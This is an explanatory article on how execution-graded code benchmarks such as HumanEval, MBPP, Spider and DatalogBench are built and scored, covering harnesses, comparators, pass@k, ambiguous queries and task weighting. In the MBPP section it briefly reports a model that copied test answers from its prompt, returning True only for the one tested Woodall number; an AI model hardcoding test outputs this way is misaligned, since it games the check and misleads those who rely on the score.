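# Benchmarks that grade generated code against an expected output: how they are built and what their scores show

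## What is a query, code and expected-output tuple, and how is it used to grade a model?

Code-generation benchmarks are fixed sets of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write programs. In many of these benchmarks, each task has a request in plain language, a program that fulfils the request, and that program's output. The model writes its own program from the request. Grading software then runs it and gives credit if its output matches the stored output. Nobody has to read the code, so researchers can grade thousands of programs with little effort. Researchers use the method for database questions, data analysis, mathematics problems and short library functions.

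The *query* is the plain-language request. (In database work, "query" also means a command to the database, but here such commands are called SQL, after the language most databases use, or simply code.) The *reference code*, which many papers call gold code, is the program that the benchmark's authors accept as a correct answer. The *expected output* is the result stored with that program. A *tuple* is one item of the benchmark, made up of the query, reference code and expected output, together with the data and software they need.

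Take a shop whose table of orders has four rows:

| Customer | Month |
|---|---|
| Ana | March |
| Ben | March |
| Cho | April |
| Ana | April |

The query is "How many customers ordered in March?" The reference SQL code, `SELECT COUNT(DISTINCT customer) FROM orders WHERE month = 'March'`, counts the distinct names in the March rows. On these four rows it returns 2, for Ana and Ben, so the expected output is 2.

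Published items can be just as small. *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017), the paper that introduced the WikiSQL benchmark, includes one with a table of players drafted by Canadian football teams. The query is "How many CFL teams are from York College?", the SQL counts the teams in the rows whose college is York, and the result is again 2.

The expected output depends on the data as well as the query. *From Words to Code* (Khatry, Deep and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as a description plus the dataset the program has to work on. Adding a fifth row to the orders table, Dan in March, changes the expected output to 3, although the query and the reference code stay the same.

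### From the prompt to pass or fail

The software that grades a model is called a *harness*. It prompts the model, runs the program the model writes, extracts the output and compares it with the stored one. *L2CEval* (Ni, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which compares 56 models on seven benchmarks, builds each prompt from instructions, optionally some solved examples, the context and the query. For the orders tuple, the context would be the name of the table and its two columns, perhaps with a few sample rows.

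The prompt leaves out the reference code. It should also leave out the expected output, but some benchmarks include it. Austin, Odena and colleagues introduced MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems, in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). They showed the model the same three checks they used to grade it, and very occasionally the model copied the answers from the prompt. One problem asked for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63 and so on), but only one of the three checks used an actual Woodall number, 383. The model's program returned True for 383 and False for everything else.

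*DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) prevents that. Its 136 tasks require programs in Datalog, a logic language for reasoning over tables of facts. Each task has one demonstration input, whose output may appear in the prompt, but the score depends on *held-out variants*, which are further inputs, with their own expected outputs, that are never shown to the model.

The harness has to extract a program from the model's text reply. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, Chen, Tworek and colleagues cut the reply off as soon as the model began a new function, class, comment or print statement, because it would otherwise have kept writing more functions.

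The program then runs in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine. Generated code is often wrong and nobody has vetted it, so Chen and colleagues wanted to stop it from altering the host computer, reading sensitive resources or sending data out. They ran it in a container that emulates the host's resources, with firewall rules that block network traffic. Harnesses also set a time limit, which is 30 seconds in DatalogBench. A program that crashes or runs out of time fails because there is no output to compare. Li and colleagues record separately whether a program compiles, because the Datalog compiler rejects many programs before they run on any data, and a "fail" alone would not distinguish a missing declaration from a mistake in reasoning.

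If the program finishes, the harness extracts its output. Depending on the task, this may be the value a function returns, the text a script prints, or the table a database returns. In the orders example, it is a table with one cell, from which the harness reads the 2. Finally, the harness applies the *comparator*, the rule for deciding whether two outputs count as the same. The rule may require identical values or allow differences such as row order and rounding.

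In symbols, write x for the data, r for the reference code and p for the model's program. The expected output y is normally r(x), the result of running the reference code on the data. Let same(a, b) equal 1 if the comparator accepts a and b as the same output, and 0 if it does not. Then:

**p passes if same(p(x), y) = 1, and fails otherwise.**

Ni and colleagues use the same rule, and call the result a proxy for whether the program satisfies the user's intent. "Proxy" is the right word, because the query appears nowhere in the formula. The harness never consults it. Whatever connects the grade to the request runs through the reference code, the data and the comparator, and four possible answers to the orders query show how the connection can break:

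| What the model's program does | Output | Grade | Does it do what the query asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts distinct customers in the March rows | 2 | Pass | Yes |
| Counts distinct customers in the whole table | 3 | Fail | No |
| Counts the March rows | 2 | Pass | No |
| Counts distinct customers in the March rows and adds a label | "2 customers" | Fail, if the comparator wants a bare number | Yes |

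The program that counts March rows returns the number of orders the shop took, which is not what the query asks for. The number is right only because no one in this table ordered twice in March. When the harness grades a program correct although it does not do what the query asks, the result is a *false acceptance*. The labelled answer is a *false rejection*, because the harness grades it wrong although it does what the query asks.

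### Why graders run the code

A grader could also compare the model's program with the reference code as text, which requires no sandbox or data. Chen and colleagues described this in 2021 as the most common way to grade generated code. The match could be exact or approximate, and a common approximate measure was BLEU, a machine translation score based on the runs of words two texts share.

Most tasks have many correct programs, so an exact text match can reject a correct one. Zhong and colleagues give the example of the conditions "age over 18 and gender male" and "gender male and age over 18", which select the same people but don't match as text. Programs with nearly identical text can also do different things. Removing the word DISTINCT from the orders code, for example, makes it count orders.

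In 2021, two teams tested whether BLEU, which measures text overlap with a reference solution, tracks the correctness of generated programs. Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for programs from their model Codex on four randomly chosen HumanEval problems, and the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. On MBPP, Austin and colleagues found little correlation between a problem's average BLEU score and the share of programs that solved it. They pointed out that renaming variables can lower the overlap between equivalent programs. This is true whoever wrote the programs, so the argument also applies to newer models. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system for generating code in several languages, still uses an extended version of BLEU as a smooth signal early in training, when pass or fail is hard to interpret, but never to choose between models.

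In the 1990s, researchers were already grading generated code by running it. Zelle and Mooney (1996), in *Comparative Results on Using Inductive Logic Programming for Corpus-based Parser Construction*, trained a system called Chill to turn questions about United States geography into database commands. They had people with no knowledge of the system make up questions, and an analyst wrote a command for each. Chill's command counted as correct when it produced exactly the same result as the analyst's. They chose this test because researchers usually scored parsers on how well their sentence diagrams agreed with a standard, and it was unclear what such scores meant for a working application. The data became the GeoQuery benchmark, which the University of Texas at Austin distributes with 880 questions and a database of about 800 facts.

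Text matching still came to dominate. Yu, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Spider* (2018) that leading systems were by then reporting exact-match accuracy even on GeoQuery. WikiSQL, a set of 80,654 questions, had used both methods a year earlier. On its test portion, the Seq2SQL model reached 59.4% when Zhong and colleagues compared results and 48.3% when they compared text. The eleven-point gap includes correct programs with unexpected wording. It may also include wrong programs that happened to return the right result, and the two scores don't show how many there were of each. Zhong and colleagues knew that wrong programs could pass when only results were compared. For example, a program that counts names and one that counts social security numbers give the same total unless people with different names share a number. *SQLNet* (2017) added a compromise, rewriting both programs in a standard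 form before comparing them.

Spider, with 10,181 questions over 200 databases, went back to comparing code. It broke each SQL command into components and compared these as unordered sets, so column order did not matter. It reported no execution scores at first because models did not have to fill in values such as names and dates, and a command without its values cannot run. The paper recommended eventually using both measures, since matching can reject a correct command with an unfamiliar structure, while execution can accept a wrong one that happens to return the same result, such as an empty value.

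Benchmarks for general programming languages made this change by using test cases. *SPoC* (2019) used public and hidden tests to grade C++ programs, and in 2021 HumanEval and MBPP used tests to grade short Python functions. Chen and colleagues argued that a benchmark should judge code as developers do, and developers generally accept new code only once it passes its tests. *DS-1000* (2022) extended execution-based grading to data science, with a thousand problems across seven Python libraries.

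### One stored output or many

A unit test, the kind of check that programmers write for their own code, may look like something other than a stored output. It usually has the same parts. One MBPP problem calls for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word, and one of its tests is `assert remove_Occ("hello","l") == "heo"`. The input is "hello" with the letter l, the expected output is "heo", and the double equals sign is the comparator. A suite of m such tests is a set of m input-output pairs for one query, and the rule becomes:

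**p passes if same(p(xⱼ), yⱼ) = 1 for every j from 1 to m.**

The orders tuple is the smallest case, with m = 1. Each item of MathQA-Python, the second benchmark of Austin and colleagues, also has m = 1. Its query is a mathematical word problem that includes the numbers, and the program must produce a single stored answer.

The number of tests per problem, m, varies widely between benchmarks. MBPP has three and HumanEval an average of 7.7. DS-1000 averages only 1.6, according to *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024). Ouyang, Huang and colleagues consider that too few, and in *DSCodeBench*, a 2026 successor to DS-1000, they give each problem a script that generates 200 test inputs by default. In DatalogBench, 57 of the 136 tasks still have only one held-out variant, and so a single expected output.

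Extra pairs make a wrong program less likely to pass. If the orders query is also tested on a second table, in which Ana orders twice in March, the program that counts rows fails. But a program must match on every pair, so one faulty expected output is enough to reject a correct program, and a longer suite is more likely to contain such an error. Some researchers soften the rule by also reporting the percentage of tests passed. Chen and colleagues avoided that figure. A program that is wrong only on the one difficult input would still get most of the credit by that measure.

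### From single grades to a score

The simplest score is the *pass rate*, the share of tuples on which the model's program passes. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may pass a tuple on one attempt and fail it on the next. Researchers therefore often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k programs for the same query passes. The measure goes back to SPoC, and its original form generates k programs per problem and counts the problems that at least one of them solves. This count varies a good deal between runs because each problem's result depends on a single random set of k programs.

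Chen and colleagues replaced this with a steadier estimate. Generate n programs for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and let c be the number that pass. Then:

**pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)**

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The denominator is the number of possible groups of k programs, and the numerator is the number of those groups that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that a randomly picked group contains no correct program. The benchmark's score is the average over all problems.

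Suppose a model writes ten programs for the orders query and three of them pass. For k = 1 there are ten possible picks, seven of which fail, so pass@1 = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share that passed. For k = 5 there are 252 possible groups, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Calculating pass@5 directly from the 0.30, as 1 − (1 − 0.30)⁵, gives 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It treats the five programs as draws with replacement, so the same failure can turn up twice in one group.

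The choice of k changes what the score means. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The larger figure applies to a user who can recognise the right program among a hundred, and in practice that user would need the tests. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Codex that they had trained further. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. With a hundred programs per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests picked the program, but only 44.5% when the pick was the program to which the model gave the highest average probability. Khatry and colleagues consider about three candidates a realistic number to show a person.

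Austin and colleagues report a similar spread on MBPP. In one setting, their largest model wrote 80 programs for each problem and solved 58.4% of the problems with at least one of them, but only 16.8% of all its programs were correct. Many of the solved problems had only one or two correct programs out of the 80.

According to *PythonSaga* (2024), most code models are evaluated at k = 1, but n varies widely. StarCoder's developers used 200 programs per problem for open models and 20 for models they could reach only through a paid interface. At k = 1, a smaller n makes the estimate noisier but doesn't raise or lower it on average. The randomness setting does shift the estimate. For one mid-sized Codex model, a low setting gave the best pass@1 and a high setting gave the best pass@100, since variety helps only when one success among many attempts is enough. False acceptances also matter more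 as k grows, because one wrong program that happens to print 2 marks the orders query as solved, even if all the others fail.

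## Who writes the queries, and what makes a query gradable?

Comparing a program's output with a stored one is fair only if the query, together with its data and any accompanying notes, allows just one correct output. Such a query is *output-determined*, though many different programs may produce that output. Li and colleagues required every task in DatalogBench to be output-determined.

Ordinary questions often have more than one correct answer. In the shop's table of orders, March and April each have two rows, so "Which month had the most orders?" has two good answers. If the reference code returns March, a program that returns April fails. Colleagues can resolve this ambiguity in conversation, but benchmark authors have to find and remove it in advance. How much work that takes depends on who wrote the queries.

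### Sources of queries

Some authors write the queries themselves. Chen and colleagues wrote all 164 HumanEval problems by hand because they had trained Codex on a large part of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub already held solutions to problems from many sources, including more than ten public collections of solutions to Codeforces contest problems. New problems have no published solutions for a model to train on, at least until someone posts them, and the authors know what they meant by each problem. But a small team can write only a limited number of problems, and HumanEval covers a narrow range. *NaturalCodeBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96.9% of HumanEval consists of algorithm and basic programming problems.

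Crowd workers can supply more queries. Austin and colleagues had workers with basic knowledge of Python write the 974 MBPP problems, each with a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests. They asked for descriptions that a person could turn into code without asking for clarification. Some descriptions were still unclear. For example, "Write a python function to count the number of squares in a rectangle" doesn't specify which squares to count. In other problems, the function converted a decimal result to a whole number before returning it, and the tests expected the whole number.

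Austin and colleagues then edited and pruned part of the set by hand, leaving 426 problems that they considered unambiguous to a human. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, their model scored 63% with the original wording and tests and 79% with the edited ones. Clearer wording may not account for all 16 points, because the editing also standardised the functions' arguments and made the tests match the text.

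Questions from forums show what programmers need in practice. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces ODEX, which has 945 queries with code from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The queries are in English, Spanish, Japanese and Russian, and the code uses 79 libraries, compared with four in HumanEval. Forum users don't write their questions as test items, so Wang and colleagues started from two collections in which annotators had already checked and clarified the questions, and hired four students to help write 1,707 tests. Some questions still had no fixed output. If the code draws random integers from 3 to 5, for instance, the test can only check that the results lie in that range. The answers on Stack Overflow are also public, so a model may have trained on them.

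Requests that people type into a coding assistant are closer still to real use. Zhang and colleagues took the 402 Python and Java problems in NaturalCodeBench from the online service CodeGeeX, using only requests from people who had consented. In one problem, the user wants a function that reads a text file, numbers the headings at every level and returns the result without changing the original file. The problems average 78 words, against 23 in HumanEval and 16 in MBPP.

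Zhang and colleagues made the requests gradable by discarding any that contained no task, involved randomness, or lacked a single definitive output for each input. GPT-3.5 did the first round of filtering and people did the second, which together removed more than 80% of the requests. The benchmark therefore represents only gradable requests, which may differ from the rest in other ways too. Users seldom specify a function's name, so each prompt includes one sample test that shows it, and the harness excludes that test from grading.

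Templates produce queries in bulk. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) built PowerCodeBench for pandapower, a Python library that simulates electricity grids. A generator fills 54 query templates with different networks, changes and quantities to make 2,000 items. Templates give the researchers exact control over each query, but the items vary less than their number suggests, since a single template can account for as many as 171 of them. When Wu and colleagues treated items as independent, they found that the models in each of two pairs were equivalent to within five percentage points. They could no longer establish this when they resampled whole templates instead.

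Domain experts know which details matter. For the same project, two practising power engineers wrote 20 requests from scratch. Their corrections covered details that an outsider could easily leave unspecified, such as how to number the connection points of a grid, when a line counts as overloaded and when a procedure should stop. This work takes experts' time, and 20 queries are too few to compare models precisely. Wu and colleagues used them only to test how well their system predicts the library functions a request will need.

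Language models can write queries at almost no cost, but people still have to check them. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite the HumanEval and MBPP descriptions so that each contained a particular fault. Five researchers reviewed the rewrites, rating 85% as something a user might write and finding the intended fault in 93%. The team corrected the rest by hand. Li and colleagues excluded all model-written text from DatalogBench so that the models under test would not be answering questions written by similar models.

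### Writing an output-determined query by hand

Li and colleagues gave their annotators three rules. The question must name every output that the harness will grade. It must use precise quantifiers, such as "at least one", "exactly" and "all". And its technical terms must be those of the field the task belongs to. Queries about numbers and tables also need rules for units, rounding, ties and the form of the answer. The orders table, small as it is, gives an example of each problem:

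| Query | Left open | Outputs that fit | Rewritten query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers ordered in March and April? | Quantifier | Ana; or Ana, Ben and Cho | Which customers placed at least one order in each of the two months, March and April? |
| Which month had the most orders? | Tie | March; April; or both | List every month that has the highest number of orders, in calendar order. |
| What share of customers ordered in March? | Unit and rounding | 0.67; 66.7; or 2/3 | What percentage of all customers in the table placed at least one order in March? Round to one decimal place and omit the percent sign. |
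| Show the March customers. | Output form | Two names; or two full rows | Return one column with the name of each customer who placed at least one order in March. List each name once, in alphabetical order. |

The query from the first section, "How many customers ordered in March?", needs less repair. Under the same rules it becomes:

> From the orders table, return the number of different customers who placed at least one order in March. Each name in the customer column stands for one person. Return a single whole number with no label.

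The phrase "different customers" rules out counting orders. The second sentence covers the case where two people are called Ana. A model can tell from the third sentence that the answer "2 customers" may fail.

An example can clarify an ambiguous description. One HumanEval problem asks for the sum of the odd elements "in even positions" of a list, and says that the list 5, 8, 7, 1 should give 12. The example shows that positions are counted from zero, as in Python, so 5 and 7 are the elements in even positions. Someone who counted from one would look at 8 and 1 instead and return 1, because 8 is even. Such an example should use an input that the harness doesn't grade, as in DatalogBench.

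Li and colleagues found that 25 of their 136 tasks have queries that are complete only for a reader who knows the field. Many questions about program analysis, for instance, depend on a single term, such as an "escaping" object, which usually means one that other code can still reach after the function that created it has finished. For 15 of the 25 tasks, they judged the vocabulary to be beyond common knowledge and added a note to the prompt explaining it. They left the other ten without a note, assuming the reader already knows the terms.

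They argue that the benchmark is meant to test reasoning, and that a model that doesn't know what "escaping" means has failed at vocabulary. Models solved 45.6% of the tasks with a note, 26.5% of the ten without one, and 61.3% of the remaining tasks. The difference between the first two figures doesn't show that the notes helped, because the groups are small and their programs differ in complexity.

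**Leaving out the method.** A note or query can also reveal too much of the solution. Many DatalogBench tasks require the model to break a problem into intermediate tables of its own, so the notes explain terms and values but never mention those tables. Wu and colleagues set a similar rule when they had engineers rewrite 84 requests from pandapower's forum and issue tracker. The engineers could not add solution steps or function names, or change the network, the operation, the type of analysis or the quantity requested.

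In the orders query, "the number of different customers" describes the result, while "apply COUNT(DISTINCT customer)" gives the solution. The two are harder to separate when the only exact description of a result is the procedure that produces it. Li and colleagues dropped three tasks because they could not make the questions determinate without restating the reference code.

Authors know what they meant, so they have trouble seeing gaps in their own task descriptions. Li and colleagues therefore gave 24 of their finished descriptions to three reviewers who had seen neither the reference code nor the expected outputs. All three judged 11 of the 24 to be self-contained. At least one reviewer considered another 11 underdetermined, despite the care taken over the benchmark, and the last two raised only questions of domain knowledge. An objection doesn't prove that a query has two answers, and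 reviewers can also miss gaps. Li and colleagues had mixed in six descriptions with a key sentence removed, and two reviewers flagged all six, but the third flagged only three.

Larger tasks have the same problem. *TestJack* (2026) covers DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark whose authors wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. The paper classes 29 of the 113 prompts as underspecified, meaning that the prompt omits at least one requirement and that most models with passing attempts at the task skipped that requirement. One of these prompts could have been fixed by adding a sentence and an example.

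### What wording does to scores

Li and colleagues measured how two kinds of extra information in the prompt affected scores. The basic prompt contained the question and the names and types of the input and output tables. Adding one example input with its output raised the average score of six models by 6.9 percentage points. Adding a written description of each table raised it by only 1.4 points, averaged over prompts with and without an example, a gain that could not be distinguished from zero. A second example, tested on 40 of the tasks, produced no clear further gain.

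Wu and colleagues tested whether results on template queries carry over to human phrasing. People wrote 80 new queries for PowerCodeBench scenarios, keeping the task, difficulty and requested quantity but none of the template's wording. Nine open-weight models answered these queries in one unassisted attempt, and separately with assistance, which consisted of relevant pandapower documentation and up to three rounds of repair, including after a wrong value.

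| Average score of nine models | 80 human-phrased queries | All 2,000 template queries |
|---|---|---|
| Without assistance | 12.2% | 6.4% |
| With assistance | 46.8% | 53.6% |
| Gain from assistance | 34.6 points | 47.2 points |

Scores were higher on the human-phrased queries in one condition and lower in the other, so human phrasing did not simply make the queries harder. The main finding, that assistance helps, held for every model on both sets. The gain was about a quarter smaller on the human-phrased queries, possibly because Wu and colleagues had adapted part of the assistance to the mix of functions that the template queries call for.

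The differences are also uncertain. With 80 queries, a model's score has a standard error of about five points, and the comparison is with all 2,000 items rather than the template versions of the same 80. With assistance, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 36.3% to 20.0%, while the 70B version's rose from 57.5% to 61.3%. A benchmark built only from templates can therefore give a misleading score for a particular model even if the broad ranking holds.

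Faulty wording had a much larger effect in the experiment by Larbi and colleagues. GPT-4 produced three versions of each HumanEval and MBPP description. The *incomplete* version left out a necessary detail, the *ambiguous* version allowed more than one reading, and the *contradictory* version made conflicting demands. Seven models then wrote programs from the original and altered descriptions: GPT-4, and a smaller and a larger model each from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5 families. The tests stayed the same throughout. Averaged over the seven models, these shares of the programs passed:

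| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

Larbi and colleagues attribute the drops to a lack of robustness in the models. But the tests did not change with the descriptions, so a reasonable answer to a changed description can fail. One MBPP problem asks for the volume of a triangular prism. The incomplete version omits the word "triangular", and the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input. That works for a prism of any shape, but the tests expect a function that first calculates the area of a triangle. When a description is contradictory, no program can do everything it asks, so a low score is weak evidence about the model's ability to write code.

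The harness can't distinguish these cases from ordinary mistakes. GPT-4's programs for the contradictory HumanEval descriptions ran without error 95% of the time, yet only 6.7% passed. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model was bad at programming.

Larbi and colleagues point out that the models may have seen the original problems in training. If so, any change of wording would remove an advantage, which may also explain part of the drop. The models are several generations old, and newer ones may guess the intended meaning more often, though no model can reliably recover a detail missing from both the query and its context.

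It would help if models could pick out faulty queries before a benchmark's release. Larbi and colleagues tested models on 300 original and 300 altered descriptions, scoring the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model scored 0.47, and some scored slightly below 0. Almost every model had the most trouble identifying ambiguous descriptions. Current models may do better than these 2025 results, but a benchmark author would need to test a checking model on queries with known faults, much as Li and colleagues tested their human reviewers.

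### Precise queries and natural ones

When a query is precise, a failed grade is evidence against the program. If a query has two reasonable readings and the benchmark stores the output for only one, the score partly reflects luck or familiarity with the benchmark writers' habits. Precision also makes scores easier to compare, because every model is attempting the same task.

The case for natural queries is that people rarely write as clearly as benchmark authors. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) points out that current benchmarks mainly measure performance under idealised conditions, because their makers curate the descriptions for clarity, whereas real requirements often have several plausible interpretations. Part of a programmer's job is to work out what someone wants. Fully specified queries don't test this, so a model could do well on them and still be frustrating to work with.

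NaturalCodeBench offers only limited evidence of this gap. Among the 2024 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-4 scored 80.5% on HumanEval but 52.8% on NaturalCodeBench. The rankings also changed. The largest Llama 3 model they tested fell from fourth on HumanEval to tenth on NaturalCodeBench, while GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from eighteenth to eighth. HumanEval scores were therefore a poor guide to performance on practical requests, but the results don't establish that vague wording was the reason. Zhang and colleagues had already removed requests without a definitive output, and the remaining problems also involve files, images and data tables that HumanEval lacks.

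A query can be worded naturally and still have a single correct output. Some PowerCodeBench items refer to "the most heavily loaded line", as an engineer might, instead of giving the line's number, and the simulation determines which line it is. With documentation in the prompt but no repair rounds, every model scored lower on these items than on those with explicit numbers. The largest Qwen model, for example, solved 50.0% of them, compared with 67.0% of the explicit single-step items. Part of the difficulty is the extra work of finding the line, which is fair to test because the query and the data together still determine the answer.

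Requests that are missing information need a different kind of test. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) takes complete problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark with hidden tests, and deletes one to three details from each. For every deletion, it stores the question a model should ask and the correct answer. Graders can check whether a model notices what is missing, and they can still run the hidden tests on the finished program because the original problem was complete.

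Such an exchange is closer to how people use coding assistants. In an early experiment by Austin and colleagues, a model's success rate rose from 30% without human feedback to 65% after up to four turns of dialogue, in which people clarified the request and pointed out mistakes. A precise query is better for a benchmark that allows only one reply and compares it with one stored output, because the model has to guess what a vague one means and the harness cannot give credit for a sensible question.

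## Which kinds of task should be covered, and how many of each?

A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of tasks as well as on the model. On *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a code-completion benchmark that weights six categories of task equally, GPT-5.5 passed 43.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 43.3%. DeepSeek would lead by 1.5 points if the category for extending a pattern in existing code counted twice, and GPT-5.5 would lead by 2.8 if syntax completion counted twice instead.

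A benchmark's score describes performance on the categories of task it includes, and the score is more precise when each category has more tasks.

### Where categories come from

Authors can take their categories from an existing description of the field before they write any tasks. *CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 185 Python tasks in ten categories, drawn mainly from the Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge, a reference work from the IEEE Computer Society. The largest category is algorithms and data structures, with 30 tasks, and the smallest is object-oriented design, with 13. Listing the categories first makes gaps visible, because a topic such as concurrency stays on the list even if nobody has written a task for it.

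A second author, who had not written the tasks, reviewed the category labels of the first 138 and confirmed 133 of them. The other five kept their original labels after discussion. This is good agreement, although confirming an existing label is easier than choosing the same one independently, and the check did not cover 50 tasks written later. It also did not test whether these are the right ten categories. A body of knowledge describes what a field contains but not how often anyone needs each part. The task counts in CodeAssay reflect its authors' judgement of how broad each area is. The benchmark's entry rules also exclude a good deal of ordinary work, since every task needs a compact, self-contained solution, and only one uses a third-party package.

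Usage records can supply that missing information. Kumarappan and colleagues had access to internal records of more than a billion code completions, including whether the programmer accepted, edited or rejected each one. They sampled 50,000, favouring those that programmers had rejected or heavily edited. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of these by situation and type of failure, and the team merged the labels into six categories. To be kept, a category had to account for at least 5% of the poorly received completions in at least four of six programming languages and work as a self-contained task.

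These categories describe where an existing assistant struggled, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but don't represent all use. The 5% rule drops rare needs, even important ones. The records also cover only what people tried to do with a completion tool, so debugging and restructuring code are missing. Outsiders can't check the categories against the records, which are private.

Kumarappan and colleagues had usage data but gave every language 300 tasks, 50 per category, so that each language had enough tasks to compare models. In the usage data, Python and JavaScript made up about 55% of the completions, and C++ and C# about 8–10% each. The overall score therefore doesn't estimate how often a user's completion would succeed.

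The code can also supply the categories. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025) built the 2,454 tasks in *DOMAINEVAL* automatically from functions in public GitHub repositories and sorted them into six domains. They gave each function the domain of its repository, which they judged from the repository's topic labels and introductory file. This takes little effort, but the results can be odd. Pandapower, the electricity-grid library, falls under "system", and freqtrade, a program for trading cryptocurrencies, falls under "cryptography". The method also needs functions that already have tests, so it leaves out code that programmers rarely test.

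BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, assigns each task to domains based on the libraries it calls. Many tasks call several libraries and can count towards more than one domain, so the domains' shares add up to more than 100%, as *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) points out. The per-domain scores therefore describe overlapping groups of tasks.

Tasks in the same domain can also require different work. BigCodeBench reports that models were good at cryptography, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark it was the weakest domain, with an average score of 33.1%. Zhu and colleagues explain that BigCodeBench's tasks require models to call cryptographic functions, while their own require models to write them. A category needs a description of what the program has to do, since a subject name alone can cover both kinds of task.

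### How uneven existing benchmarks are

When authors don't plan the mix of tasks, easy and familiar ones tend to dominate. For *PythonSaga*, five postgraduate students sorted the HumanEval problems and an equal number from MBPP into 38 programming concepts. Five of the concepts, including mathematics and control flow, covered 72.1% of the HumanEval problems and 77.3% of the MBPP ones. Fourteen concepts, including trees, graphs and linked lists, did not appear. The students could give each problem only one label, so these counts leave out secondary concepts. They also rated 84.8% of the HumanEval problems as easy.

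The problem persists in newer and more specialised benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Quantum Leap* (Seefried, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) audited five sets of tasks on programming quantum computers. In one, QuanBench-117, 40% of the tasks involve implementing a known algorithm and 34% preparing a quantum state. It has no tasks on drawing circuits, saving them to a file or running them on a particular machine, all of which Qiskit HumanEval includes. Seefried and colleagues conclude that the sets differ too much in composition for their scores to be compared.

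### Averages over tasks and over categories

In Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, 1,705 of the 2,454 tasks are in the computation domain, because those repositories offer more functions and more tests. The other five domains have between 100 and 256 tasks each. There are two common ways to turn such results into one number. If category c has n_c tasks and the model passes a share s_c of them, then:

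**average over tasks = Σ n_c s_c / Σ n_c**

**average over categories = Σ s_c / (number of categories)**

Zhu and colleagues report the average over categories, and their domain scores are enough to calculate the other. For two of their models, the choice reverses the order:

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-3.5-turbo | Phi-3-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1,705 | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Network | 256 | 59.0% | 60.2% |
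| Visualisation | 186 | 48.9% | 45.2% |
| Basic operations | 107 | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| System | 100 | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Cryptography | 100 | 31.0% | 35.0% |
| **Average over tasks** | | **72.8%** | **68.0%** |
| **Average over categories** | | **51.7%** | **53.3%** |

GPT-3.5-turbo leads on the first average because it is better at computation, which makes up 69% of the tasks. In the second average, computation counts for a sixth of the score, and one cryptography task counts as much as 17 computation tasks. Phi-3-medium's small lead on the second average could be due to chance, but the first average alone would have suggested that GPT-3.5-turbo was clearly better.

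Neither set of weights is neutral. If a benchmark's designers know how often users need each category, they can weight the categories by that frequency. If every category has the same number of tasks, the two averages are equal. *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* (2024) describes a benchmark built this way, with 200 tasks in each of 12 application domains.

### What a small category can show

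If a model passes five of the eight tasks in a category, it scores 62.5%, but another eight tasks of the same kind might have given a quite different score. A *95% confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty. If authors repeatedly drew new sets of tasks and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true pass rate on tasks of that kind.

The familiar formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n) for a pass rate p on n tasks. It works badly for small n. If a model passes all eight tasks, the standard error is zero and the formula implies complete certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions and found that even at 100, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian method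 or the *Wilson interval*, which is:

**[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96**

For five passes out of eight, p is 0.625 and z²/n is 0.480. The midpoint is (0.625 + 0.240)/1.480, or 0.584, and the distance to each end is 0.279, so the interval runs from about 31% to 86%. For eight passes out of eight, it runs from 68% to 100%.

The score on a whole benchmark is much more precise. If a model passes 80% of 185 tasks, the number in CodeAssay, the interval is about 74% to 85%, or roughly plus or minus 6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it would take about four times as many.

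Seefried and colleagues found that the intervals for mid-range models spanned 40 to 80 percentage points in Qiskit HumanEval categories of five to nine tasks. They collected five programs per task from each model, but repeated attempts at the same few tasks don't show how the model would do on others. PythonSaga covers more concepts than HumanEval, but with about five problems for each, it cannot measure a model's ability on any one concept very precisely.

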